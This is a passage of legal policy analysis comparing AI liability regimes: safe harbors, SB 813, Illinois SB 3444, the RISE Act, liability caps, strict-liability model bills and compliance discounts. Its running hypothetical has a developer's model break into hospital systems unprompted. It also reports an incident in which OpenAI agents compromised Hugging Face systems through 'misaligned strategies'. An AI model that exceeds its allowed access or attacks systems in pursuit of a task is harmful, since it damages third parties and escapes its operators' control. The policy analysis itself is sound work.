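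Developers who can choose their verifier have a reason to choose a lenient one. To counter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent verifier's license, which would strip the protection from all of that verifier's clients. Suppose Larkfield and a rival both choose the most lenient verifier. The rival's model causes a major accident, and the commission finds that the verifier ignored the rival's violations. Larkfield loses its safe harbor too, though its own conduct has not changed. This risk gives Larkfield a reason to choose a stricter verifier from the start.

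Ball admits that revoking a verifier's license is a blunt instrument and wants the commission to do it only after serious misconduct. Only a few companies build frontier models, and if one verifier certified most of them, revoking its license would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits in a day. Commissioners might hesitate for that reason, so the threat works best when no verifier has many clients.

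The certificate's protection is also limited to misuse. When Larkfield's model broke into a hospital's systems during an ordinary task, the customer had done nothing wrong, so the certificate would not help Larkfield against the hospital's suit. Ball thinks few people would dispute that a developer should answer for a model that escapes its test environment and starts defrauding strangers. But if the customer had told the model to get certain records by any means it could find, Larkfield's lawyers would call the break-in misuse and the hospital's lawyers would call it a malfunction. As models do more on their own, more cases would depend on this distinction, which would bring back some of the uncertainty the scheme is meant to remove.

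Ball offers weaker versions for legislators who find a full safe harbor too generous. One would give full protection only for smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that ceiling, the developer would have either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. He notes that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any litigation, which is hard. Another version would replace the safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption for every claim, but he expects some developers would then decline to take part.

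### What happened to SB 813

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025 with Fathom, an AI policy group, as its sponsor. His office said the standards would be voluntary and certified developers would be eligible for "certain legal protections". Ball held a fellowship at Fathom when he published his paper. Fathom also hoped to become one of the certifiers, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) recorded its estimate that only a handful of organizations would qualify. The proposal, the bill and a likely certifier were thus closely connected, though this doesn't make the arguments wrong.

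The legal effect of a certificate shrank as the bill moved through the Legislature.

| Version | Who designates the certifiers | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Attorney general | A complete defense to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 1, 2025 | Attorney general | A rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 5, 2026 | A new state commission | None |
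| June 16, 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | None |
| Signed September 9, 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence |

The March draft called its protection an affirmative defense, but it worked as a safe harbor. A defendant only had to show that the model was certified on the day of the injury. The protection went well beyond Ball's proposal by covering malfunctions as well as misuse, and businesses that used a certified model as well as its developer. Even recklessness did not defeat it.

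The Judiciary Committee's analysis gave the example of a company that buys certified driving software for its fleet, notices serious faults, and sends the cars out anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The analysis warned that companies would have a reason not to examine certified products, since anything they learned might later be evidence of intent.

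McNerney agreed to amendments, and the committee approved the bill 10 to 0. The amended bill gave developers a presumption of reasonable care but gave no protection to businesses that used their models. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. A presumption that weak would have changed few verdicts, and it would not have protected Larkfield against its engineer's memo.

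The bill stalled that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported in October that Fathom planned to try again, and Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said the type of legal protection would change. The January 2026 draft, as described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), no longer included the protection. Fathom still defended the bill as a combination of "legal risk mitigation, regulatory innovation, and business incentive alignment". TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it offered near-total immunity, now objected that it lacked clear incentives.

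TechNet's opposition to both versions weakens the claim that developers would accept checks in return for protection. In 2025 it objected to new certifying bodies and to the limited role for industry, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the vague criteria. These trade associations are the industry's main lobbyists, but a frontier developer with more to fear from catastrophic claims might have valued the immunity more.

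The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) explains that the summer version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if a companion bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, also passed. Under SB 813, a seven-member commission would have written standards for AI audits, and AB 1405 would have set up a registry of auditors. Trade groups opposing AB 1405 had written that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent". If so, that is also a problem for proposals to let auditors' certificates bar lawsuits.

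The law that Governor Newsom signed includes neither the commission nor the link to AB 1405. It gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the text. Developers do not have to hire these organizations, which may charge market rates to the companies they assess but may not accept payment that depends on the result.

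The law kept neither a bar to liability nor a presumption. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, whether an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", which is roughly the common-law rule. The clause doesn't require the developer to have passed the audit, so, read literally, it also lets a victim rely on an audit that found serious faults. It may be some time before anyone knows which standards count, because the agency now identifies standards mainly to choose good auditors, whereas the commission would have published standards for the audits themselves.

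The law did keep a little protection for developers that fall short of a standard, since it does not create liability "solely for failure to comply" with one. Without that clause, a victim might have argued that failing to meet the standard was itself negligence, as breaking a safety statute often is.

SB 813 now offers less than the weakest version Ball was willing to consider, so it will be a fair test of whether developers volunteer without a shield. Some might, according to Ball, because a certificate could help them sell to cautious corporate customers, which could be worth more to them than avoiding a government fine.

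### Illinois SB 3444, clause by clause

In Illinois, Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in February 2026. Cutinello described it as an OpenAI initiative, and Munis (2026) reported that Anthropic backed an opposing bill. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes WIRED as reporting that several policy experts considered SB 3444 more extreme than anything OpenAI had supported before.

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers of frontier models from liability. It defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing power. The protection covered only "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear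 weapon with the model's help, or from the model doing something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

A developer would not have been liable for such a harm if it met these conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety protocol on its website and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a transparency report when it released the model, summarizing its risk assessments and what it did about the risks it found.

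A careless developer could therefore still be protected. The second condition also left a gap. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor for critical harm after release, but the developer only had to follow the protocol up to release. A company that stopped monitoring after release would have kept its protection unless a court found that stopping was reckless.

The protocol had to include a "high-level summary" of the developer's testing, danger thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and several similar matters. The rules set no minimum level of safety. A developer had to say what actions it might take if a model crossed a threshold, but it did not have to set the threshold low or hold back a model that crossed it. It could also redact information to protect trade secrets. No outside body had to approve the protocol or check that the developer had followed it, so the main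 version of the trade required disclosure but not inspection.

SB 3444 waived the publication conditions if the developer did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risk between the new model and one it had evaluated earlier in a substantially similar way. Early drafts of SB 1047 had a comparable shortcut, but the earlier model had to be exempt as not hazardous. Under SB 3444 the earlier model could be dangerous, so long as the developer had evaluated it. The clause did guard against gradual drift, because a developer that released five slightly stronger models in a row would have had to compare the fifth with the last one it had evaluated. But the waiver still held if a model turned out to be much more dangerous than anyone had reason to expect.

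SB 3444 also had several routes to deemed compliance. A developer that had produced a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Or it could sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for testing and letting the government release information about models already on the market. These routes could have brought in real outside scrutiny, which the basic route didn't. But the bill did not make the shield depend on whether a developer obeyed the European rules after agreeing to them. A developer using the federal route had to certify its agreement to the attorney general, and a materially false certification would have violated the act, though the bill named no penalty.

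Compliance with another state's substantially similar framework would also have counted. A developer might have gained immunity in Illinois by complying with California's SB 53, which does not grant that immunity in California. The act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

Suppose Larkfield's model breaks into hospital networks across Illinois and does $2 billion of damage. No human directed it, so this is a critical harm. Larkfield published its protocol and followed it. The hospitals could argue that the protocol ignored a foreseeable danger, but the bill required only a summary of the tests a developer uses, and Larkfield had no tests for break-ins. Its liability would depend on whether it was reckless, which usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk. The engineer's memo shows that Larkfield knew of the danger, but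 the parties could dispute whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss is substantial.

If the damage came to $900 million instead, the shield would not apply, and Larkfield would probably lose under ordinary negligence law. Its lawyers would do better to argue that its model had caused enough damage to qualify for the shield. The bill would also have covered only liability for harms that had already happened, so a state could still have fined a developer for creating a risk.

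The bill did not advance. The Illinois General Assembly's status page, *AI Model Safety* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline several times and sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026. Around the same time, the legislature passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported SB 315, and the committee's summary lists no liability shield. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill that would require audits twice a year by organizations licensed by a federal center.

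These bills undercut the claim that legislators must offer developers immunity to get outside checks. Legislators can require the checks, and at least two leading developers have accepted that. A defender of Ball's scheme could reply that the Illinois audits mainly test whether a developer has complied with the law and its own plan, whereas his verifiers would hold it to a higher standard of care. Developers might need an inducement to accept that standard, though none has yet faced the choice.

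### Narrower shields and capped damages

U.S. Senator Lummis's RISE Act (*S. 2081*, 2025) offers a smaller trade. It would give developers immunity from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish a model specification and a model card, which is a technical document on the product's training data, testing, intended uses and limitations. They would also have to give professionals clear documentation of how the product fails. They could redact trade secrets only if the secrets had nothing to do with safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

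The theory is that professionals already have a duty to understand their tools, and can do so only if developers are open about them. Suppose a developer discloses that its medical tool handles children's doses badly, and a doctor relies on it for a child anyway. The injured child's family would sue the doctor, who had the warning, and the developer would be immune.

The developer would have to keep its documents up to date. If it discovered a serious new fault on March 1, it would have 30 days to publish it, and it would still be immune if the fault hurt a patient on March 20. If it had published nothing by April 10 and the missing warning led to an injury that day, it would lose its immunity for that injury. Immunity would also not cover fraud or reckless or willful misconduct.

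The RISE Act matches its condition to its protection better than SB 3444 does, because the published information goes to someone who can act on it. A doctor who reads about a dosing fault can check the dose, but nobody living near a chemical attack could have protected themselves by reading a developer's transparency report. The RISE Act does little about catastrophe, though, because most of the victims would not be clients of a professional who could act on the information.

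A legislature could also let victims sue but limit what a certified developer pays, on the model of the Price-Anderson Act. Congress passed the act in 1957 because private companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Each reactor operator must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every other operator contributes, up to a combined total of roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more. In the most serious accidents, operators also give up their main defenses, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

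The size of the harm affects these proposals in quite different ways. Imagine that a customer uses a model to make a chemical agent and contaminates a port, injuring nobody. The developer was careless about misuse but not grossly so, and it holds whatever certificate or has published whatever protocol the scheme requires. Leaving aside what the customer owes, the developer would pay:

| Scheme | $200 million in damage | $2 billion in damage |
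|---|---|---|
| Ball's full safe harbor | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ball's version with a $500 million ceiling | Nothing | All of it, unless a presumption of care saves the developer |
| SB 813, March 2025 draft | Nothing | Nothing |
| SB 813 as signed | All of it | All of it |
| Illinois SB 3444 | All of it | Nothing |
| A $1 billion cap | All of it | $1 billion |

Ball's ceiling would spare developers ordinary lawsuits but leave them exposed to liability for the catastrophes that worry legislators most, whereas the Illinois bill, SB 3444, protects them only in catastrophes. A cap on liability preserves developers' incentive to prevent moderate harms but weakens their incentive to prevent the largest ones, although insurers with money at stake might demand some precautions. An industry pool would be harder to build for AI than for nuclear power because only a handful of companies build frontier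 models, while the United States has more than 90 reactors to share the cost of an accident.

### The reply on accountability

Opponents say these bills let companies escape responsibility for the harm they do. Supporters answer that other people would remain responsible. A customer who commits fraud with a model is still guilty of fraud, and a doctor who relies on a faulty tool can still face a malpractice suit. Supporters also point out that Ball's scheme, the RISE Act and SB 3444 all leave developers liable for reckless conduct, and that Ball's would leave consumer protection and civil rights law untouched. Only the first draft of SB 813 limited its exception to intentional misconduct, and that limit was later changed.

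Supporters of this view also argue that accountability would come sooner. A developer in Ball's scheme would be audited every year and could lose its certificate before anyone was hurt, whereas under negligence law it might face no scrutiny until after a disaster. The academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 wrote that independent experts would set strong standards "while still being accountable to government leaders". How well this works depends on how strict the certifiers are, and SB 3444's basic route had no certifier.

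Ball also argues that lawsuits are a poor way to compensate people. Only about half of the money awarded in tort litigation reaches the victims, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. He cites an estimate of 85 percent for the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which largely replaced lawsuits against vaccine makers. But that program pays injured people out of a fund, and Ball's scheme has no fund. Neither did SB 813 or SB 3444. After a biological attack, the person who misused the model would be unlikely to have billions of dollars, and under these proposals the developer would owe nothing if it had been merely careless. Victims would be better off with half of a large award. The vaccine program and the Price-Anderson Act are good precedents for limiting a company's liability, but Congress paired each limit with a source of money for people who could no longer recover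 in full from the company.

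## The view that compliance should never be a defense

When a developer follows a standard and its model injures people anyway, the shields in SB 3444 and the first draft of SB 813 would usually have left the victims to bear the loss. The opposite view is that the developer should pay, even if it followed a standard, a protocol or even a regulation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, has made the most developed proposal of this kind. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has made much of the scholarly case.

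### What the developer knows and the standard leaves out

People who write a standard have to decide which dangers to cover before they have seen the models it will apply to. The developer has the model, its test results and the engineers who built it. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, describes developers as having "functionally exclusive access" to this kind of information and therefore as best placed to prevent harm.

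Suppose a standard lists twelve tests and gives a safe harbor to any developer that runs them. A thirteenth test would cost Larkfield money, could not improve its legal position, and might reveal a problem it would have to address. Larkfield would therefore have a reason to stop after the twelfth. Its own engineer knew about unprompted break-ins, and a safe harbor based on the list would give the company no reason to act on that knowledge.

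Victims are in a much worse position to find out. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see", because the relevant decisions happen inside a few laboratories. The hospital in the Larkfield example would have a strong negligence case only because the engineer wrote a memo and the hospital's lawyers obtained it. The hospital might have lost if the engineer had raised the problem only in conversation.

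The same document argues that the public can't trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care, and that frontier AI is very risky even with safeguards in place. These claims support different remedies. Negligence law already makes careless companies pay if someone can prove they were careless. Only the second claim supports making careful developers pay too.

### Why strict liability leaves no room for a compliance defense

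Strict liability makes a defendant pay for the harm its activity causes, whether or not it was careless. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Whether AI is in common usage depends largely on which activity a court considers, since many people use chatbots but very few companies train frontier models.

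Weil argued in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, that training and deploying advanced AI systems should fall into this category. One of his reasons is that negligence cases tend to examine a narrow set of precautions. A plaintiff can point to a test the developer skipped, but would find it much harder to prove that the developer should have spent another year on basic safety research or built a less capable model.

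Even if Larkfield buys the $4 million program and takes every other precaution a court would be likely to require, a 1-in-5,000 chance of a $10 billion loss remains, which is $2 million in expected harm. Three more months of research would remove this risk, but the delay would cost Larkfield $1.5 million. A court could treat the delay as a precaution that Larkfield should have taken, but the victims would have to prove that the research would have worked. If Larkfield doubts that anyone could prove this, negligence law gives it little reason to wait. Under strict liability, Larkfield would expect to pay $2 million in damages if it released now, so it would wait.

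With a compliance defense, Larkfield meets the standard, its expected liability falls to zero, and it releases the model. The public bears the $2 million risk to save the company $1.5 million. The defense removes the cost that strict liability was meant to put on the developer, and it does so for risks the standard doesn't cover, where the developer's own judgment matters most.

A weaker defense, a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, would not help Larkfield, because strict liability does not depend on whether a developer took reasonable care. A developer would still have good reasons to follow a sound standard, since fewer accidents would mean paying less in damages and an insurer might require compliance.

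The argument depends on whether frontier AI stays dangerous even when handled carefully. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* makes this the condition for asking whether negligence is an adequate framework for harm by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. There is some evidence from 2026, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation of the incident as "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Perhaps OpenAI was careful and still could not prevent the attack, or perhaps it should have isolated its agents better, in which case ordinary negligence law would cover the attack.

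Existing law may also have a gap unrelated to how careful developers are. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to prove when an AI agent acts on its own. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Weil's warning, reported by Bloomberg, that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that today's law might hold nobody responsible. LawAI, a research institute, told senators that existing law would work well in some respects but would do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI.

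### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a summary of its strict liability bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act). The institute's product liability bill is milder and builds on cases such as *Garcia v. Character.AI*. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court in that case let a product liability claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide.

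| | ARCH Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Frontier developers that helped build or release the model | Developers, distributors and businesses that deploy the model, if they were a proximate cause of the harm |
| For what harm | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Harm of any size |
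| What the victim must prove | That the model caused the harm | That a defect in the model caused the harm |
| Effect of compliance | None | Relevant, but not enough to defeat a claim |
| Attorney general penalties | Up to $5 million per violation, with no cap for critical infrastructure | None |

Under both bills, victims could collect the full amount from any one of the liable companies, which would then have to divide the cost among themselves. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. The ARCH Act exempts businesses that merely use a frontier model, although they could still be liable under other laws.

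Both model bills would also void contract clauses that require a customer to cover the developer's liability. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Both bills would void terms of service that waive a victim's right to sue, and the ARCH Act would also void terms that force the victim into arbitration.

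The ARCH Act has no clause that expressly bars a compliance defense. Compliance with industry practice comes up only in the legislative findings, which treat it as irrelevant for very dangerous activities. The operative text imposes liability "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent", which should be enough to rule out the defense, because proving that it was careful would not help a developer.

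Suppose Larkfield's model breaks into hospital networks across Illinois and does $2 billion of damage, as in the earlier example. Under the ARCH Act, Larkfield would pay all of it, and nobody would need the memo. SB 3444 had nearly the same thresholds for deaths and property damage, but under it Larkfield would have paid nothing unless it had been reckless. If the damage were $900 million, SB 3444 would have left the case to ordinary law. The ARCH Act would do the same unless the hospitals could show that the outage had significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

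The product bill is much closer to ordinary law than its title suggests. It says that following regulations, voluntary standards or industry practice "does not by itself defeat liability", so a developer could still present its compliance as evidence. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would have to consider whether the safety protocols were reasonable, whether people could realistically intervene, and how rigorous and independent the testing was. The bill lists tests for cyber risks and autonomous action, among others. Larkfield ran no test for unprompted break-ins, so it would probably lose, but the court would reach that result by judging Larkfield's conduct.

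Neither bill gives an attorney general an obvious penalty for causing a risk. The ARCH Act allows fines "per violation" without defining a violation. The section that victims would sue under makes developers liable for catastrophic harm but prohibits nothing, so a violation most naturally means causing such harm. A state that waited for harm to reach the $1 billion threshold could then add a fine of $5 million per violation, which is half of one percent of that threshold. The attorney general could also ask for an injunction, but before a disaster it isn't clear what Larkfield would have violated.

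### Objections to the Illinois shield

Safety groups attacked SB 3444 on simpler grounds. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI project, told WIRED there was no reason for existing AI companies to face reduced liability, according to the report that Miller reproduced. He also said that 90 percent of the people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll is weak evidence on compliance defenses because the question left out what a developer would have to do in exchange, and few people would favor an unconditional exemption.

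At a hearing on September 30, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, rejected proposals that would give AI companies a part in drafting regulations or exempt them from antitrust law, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. His objection to industry involvement in rulemaking applies more strongly to a defense based on the company's own protocol, as in SB 3444, than to one based on a standard written by a government body. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes some state bills that would treat AI as a product and others that would protect companies for following the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework.

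### What the view implies before anyone is hurt

Strict liability works without a standard of conduct because the injury determines who owes what. A penalty for creating risk has no injury to measure, so the legislature has to define what the developer did wrong. Each of the few ways to do this raises some version of the question strict liability avoids, which is whether the developer met a standard of conduct.

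The legislature could ban releasing a model above a certain level of danger, however careful the developer had been. Speeding laws work this way, so a driver can't escape a ticket by proving that he drove attentively. But nobody can measure the danger of a frontier model as precisely as police can measure a car's speed. If the statute forbids "unreasonable" risk instead, the court would again have to weigh the danger against the burden of avoiding it. Larkfield could not defend itself by saying that it had followed its protocol, but its test results would still matter as evidence of how dangerous the model was.

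The legislature could instead require particular conduct, as in the discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, and would face civil penalties if they did not, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Under a rule like that, compliance has to be a defense, since a developer that has done what the statute requires has not broken it. An opponent of compliance defenses can still argue that obeying one rule should not excuse breaking another. Larkfield could use its perfect record of following its plan to defend against a charge that it had ignored the plan, but not against a charge that it had released a dangerous model.

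The closest equivalent to strict liability would be a charge without any finding of blame. Each developer would pay the state an amount equal to the expected harm from its release, which for Larkfield's first model is $10 million. A careful developer would pay less because its model was safer. But someone would have to estimate the probability of harm, and a developer that paid the charge and later paid full damages would have paid twice for the same risk. Compulsory insurance would avoid the double payment, because the insurer would charge a premium based on the risk and then cover the damages.

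A legislature can adopt this view in full for damages but only in part for penalties. It can refuse to let compliance with a protocol or an outside standard settle a penalty case, but it still needs some standard for deciding whether there was a violation.

### The October 2026 proposals

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, now has a proposal for each side of this divide. On October 7 she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to her announcement on Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under that rule, a developer could not win by citing its protocol or a recognized standard as proof of care.

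Trahan has instead backed rules for conduct before any harm occurs. She and Obernolte introduced the Frontier Act in July with four cosponsors. It would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Noncompliant companies could face civil or criminal penalties. Trahan's two bills are compatible, because a developer could pass its audits, owe no penalty, and still have to pay the people its model injured.

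Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. It would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Attorneys general could also sue to block attempted hacking offenses. Larkfield would have difficulty defending itself under this bill, since the memo shows that it knew of the risk and did nothing. If it had bought the $4 million program, it could have cited the purchase as evidence that its safeguards were reasonable. Compliance could therefore help a developer's defense under the bill, although Hawley has said that companies should not call their products potentially out of control while avoiding responsibility for the harm.

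Hawley had earlier joined Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on the AI LEAD Act of 2025, which would apply product liability law to AI systems. The U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties could sue over harm from a defective design or a failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argued that strong product liability leads companies to consider safety throughout the design process.

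On the day Trahan released her draft, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms. They were preparing bills on independent testing, consumer safeguards and company liability (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*). The Trump administration also says it wants lawsuits to keep AI companies honest. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new rules, so they would leave most victims to prove negligence or a defect.

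### Unlimited exposure

Critics say that strict liability with no compliance defense would expose developers to losses they could neither predict nor limit. NBC News reported that Senator Lummis's office made a similar complaint about existing law when it introduced the RISE Act, warning that developers face "unbounded legal risk" even when trained professionals use their tools.

One reply is that the size of the liability depends on the size of the harm. If an accident does $50 billion of damage, somebody bears that loss, and a compliance defense only shifts it to people who had no say in releasing the model. The ARCH Act also limits developers' exposure by applying only to catastrophes, leaving smaller accidents to ordinary law.

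In practice, a developer's liability is limited by what it can pay, which is a bigger problem for supporters of strict liability than for developers. A company with $20 billion in assets that causes $200 billion of damage can pay at most $20 billion. It has no more financial reason to prevent that accident than to prevent one a tenth the size, and the victims go without the other $180 billion. Insurance may not close the gap, since the institute itself claims that no insurer could absorb such a loss. The ARCH Act requires no insurance and creates no fund. Making several developers liable for the same harm helps only if more than one of them contributed to the model.

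Weil's answer is to require insurance and allow punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. If Larkfield's model hacks one clinic and does $3 million of damage, and the court finds that the same behavior had a 1-in-100 chance of causing an uninsurable $50 billion loss, the court could add $500 million for that risk. Larkfield would then have to take the risk of catastrophe seriously while it could still pay. But the award would depend on the court's estimate of the probability, so Larkfield would want to lower that estimate by showing the court its tests and safeguards. Compliance would then matter as evidence about the risk, even though it was no defense to the $3 million in damages.

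Strict liability might also discourage useful models, because a developer that pays for all of the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit could hold back a model that would be good for the public on balance. This is a serious worry for a model that speeds up medical research, where most of the gain goes to patients. Supporters can answer that the government could subsidize such benefits directly, which would preserve the developer's reason to avoid accidents, but no such subsidy accompanies the model bills.

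### Hidden findings

Another objection is that developers will hide what they find, or avoid finding it, if compliance can't protect them. This is less of a problem for damages under strict liability than under negligence. The memo would ruin Larkfield's defense in a negligence case, so a nervous company might tell its engineers not to write memos. In a strict liability case, the memo doesn't affect whether Larkfield has to pay, and it might help the company prevent the accident.

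Developers are instead tempted not to keep evidence of what caused the harm. After a chemical attack, the best proof that the attacker used Larkfield's model might be the logs of his conversations with the model, and Larkfield would be better off if it had never kept them. The product bill deals with this by requiring developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer fails to produce them, the court may assume that they would have hurt its case. The ARCH Act has no such rule but needs one at least as much, because under it the victim has to prove little besides causation.

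The objection is much stronger for penalties imposed before any harm. There has been no accident to investigate, so the state's case will often consist of the developer's own tests and messages. If bad test results can lead to a fine that good practice can never prevent, developers have an incentive to test less. A legislature can counter this incentive by requiring tests, sending in auditors, protecting whistleblowers and punishing concealment separately. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan combines audits, mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protection.

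None of those measures gives a developer a reason to report a danger that no auditor has noticed. SB 1047's spring drafts did, by excusing developers that promptly reported an honest mistake about an exemption. That was a narrow compliance defense, so a legislator who wanted to rule out every compliance defense would have to give it up.

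## The view that compliance should count without deciding the case

Without a compliance defense, a developer that found its own mistake and reported it could owe as much as one that hid it. With a full safe harbor, Larkfield would owe nothing for its first release because it followed its protocol exactly, even though it ignored its engineer's memo. Many lawmakers want neither result, so they let compliance lower a penalty, shift a burden of proof or serve as evidence, and leave the rest to a court or regulator. This approach works best if a developer loses the benefit when it knew of a serious danger and did nothing.

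### Known dangers and the size of the discount

A developer's compliance is some evidence of care, because a company that has run every test in a serious protocol is less likely to have been careless than one that has run none. But the developer may know of a danger that the protocol or standard left out. A judge who can weigh both facts should reach better verdicts than a judge who may consider only one.

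How much weight compliance gets also affects what the developer does beforehand. Suppose Larkfield thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the attorney general will learn about its release, sue, and win a $10 million penalty. Skipping the $4 million program, which addresses a danger that the protocol didn't cover, would then cost Larkfield $5 million on average, so it buys the program. If a statute cuts the penalty to $6 million for developers that followed their protocols, skipping the program costs only $3 million on average, so Larkfield skips it.

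An exception for known dangers would fix this. If Larkfield forfeits the discount by ignoring the memo, its expected penalty goes back to $5 million and it buys the program. The exception can't help with dangers that nobody at the company has noticed. The discount still lowers the penalty for those and may make the company less eager to look for them.

Developers can fairly object that the exception would leave little of the discount if it counted every worry, because a company with thousands of technical staff will have a memo somewhere about nearly every danger. Legislators could limit the exception to dangers that were specific, serious and practical to reduce. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses a similar threshold to protect employees who work on safety when they report a "specific and substantial danger" to the attorney general or to certain managers. Larkfield's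 memo would meet that threshold because it described the break-ins and proposed a remedy, but a general worry about where AI is heading would not.

The exception would also need such protection for employees, because an attorney general can't use a memo that never leaves the company. It should cover dangers the company had reason to know about, as the Hawley-Murphy bill on AI agents does. Otherwise managers could keep the discount by making sure nobody told them about dangers.

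### What the enacted laws reward

No law in this table has an express exception for known dangers, though several reach a similar result by other means. The Texas and Colorado laws deal with harms such as discrimination and manipulation, and neither penalizes creating a risk of catastrophe.

| Law | Conduct rewarded | Legal effect | Who proves what | What defeats the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
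| California SB 53 (2025) | Publishing a safety protocol and following it | The developer has met its duty and owes nothing | The attorney general proves a breach | Departing from the protocol, or a misleading statement that was dishonest or unreasonable |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Much the same, with faster incident reports | As in California | The attorney general proves a breach | Departing from the protocol or failing to report an incident |
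| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | As in California | The state proves a breach | A breach, which the auditor may be the first to find |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025) | Finding a violation through testing or a qualifying internal review, or curing it within 60 days of a notice | No liability | The state proves a violation; the company proves how it found or cured it | Failing to cure, if the company did not find the violation itself |
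| Colorado AI Act (2024, replaced in 2026) | Carrying out the act's list of duties | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The company proves compliance; the attorney general rebuts | Evidence of carelessness |
| Same act | Finding and curing a violation while following a recognized risk framework | Affirmative defense | The company proves all of it | Leaving the violation uncured, or falling short of the framework |
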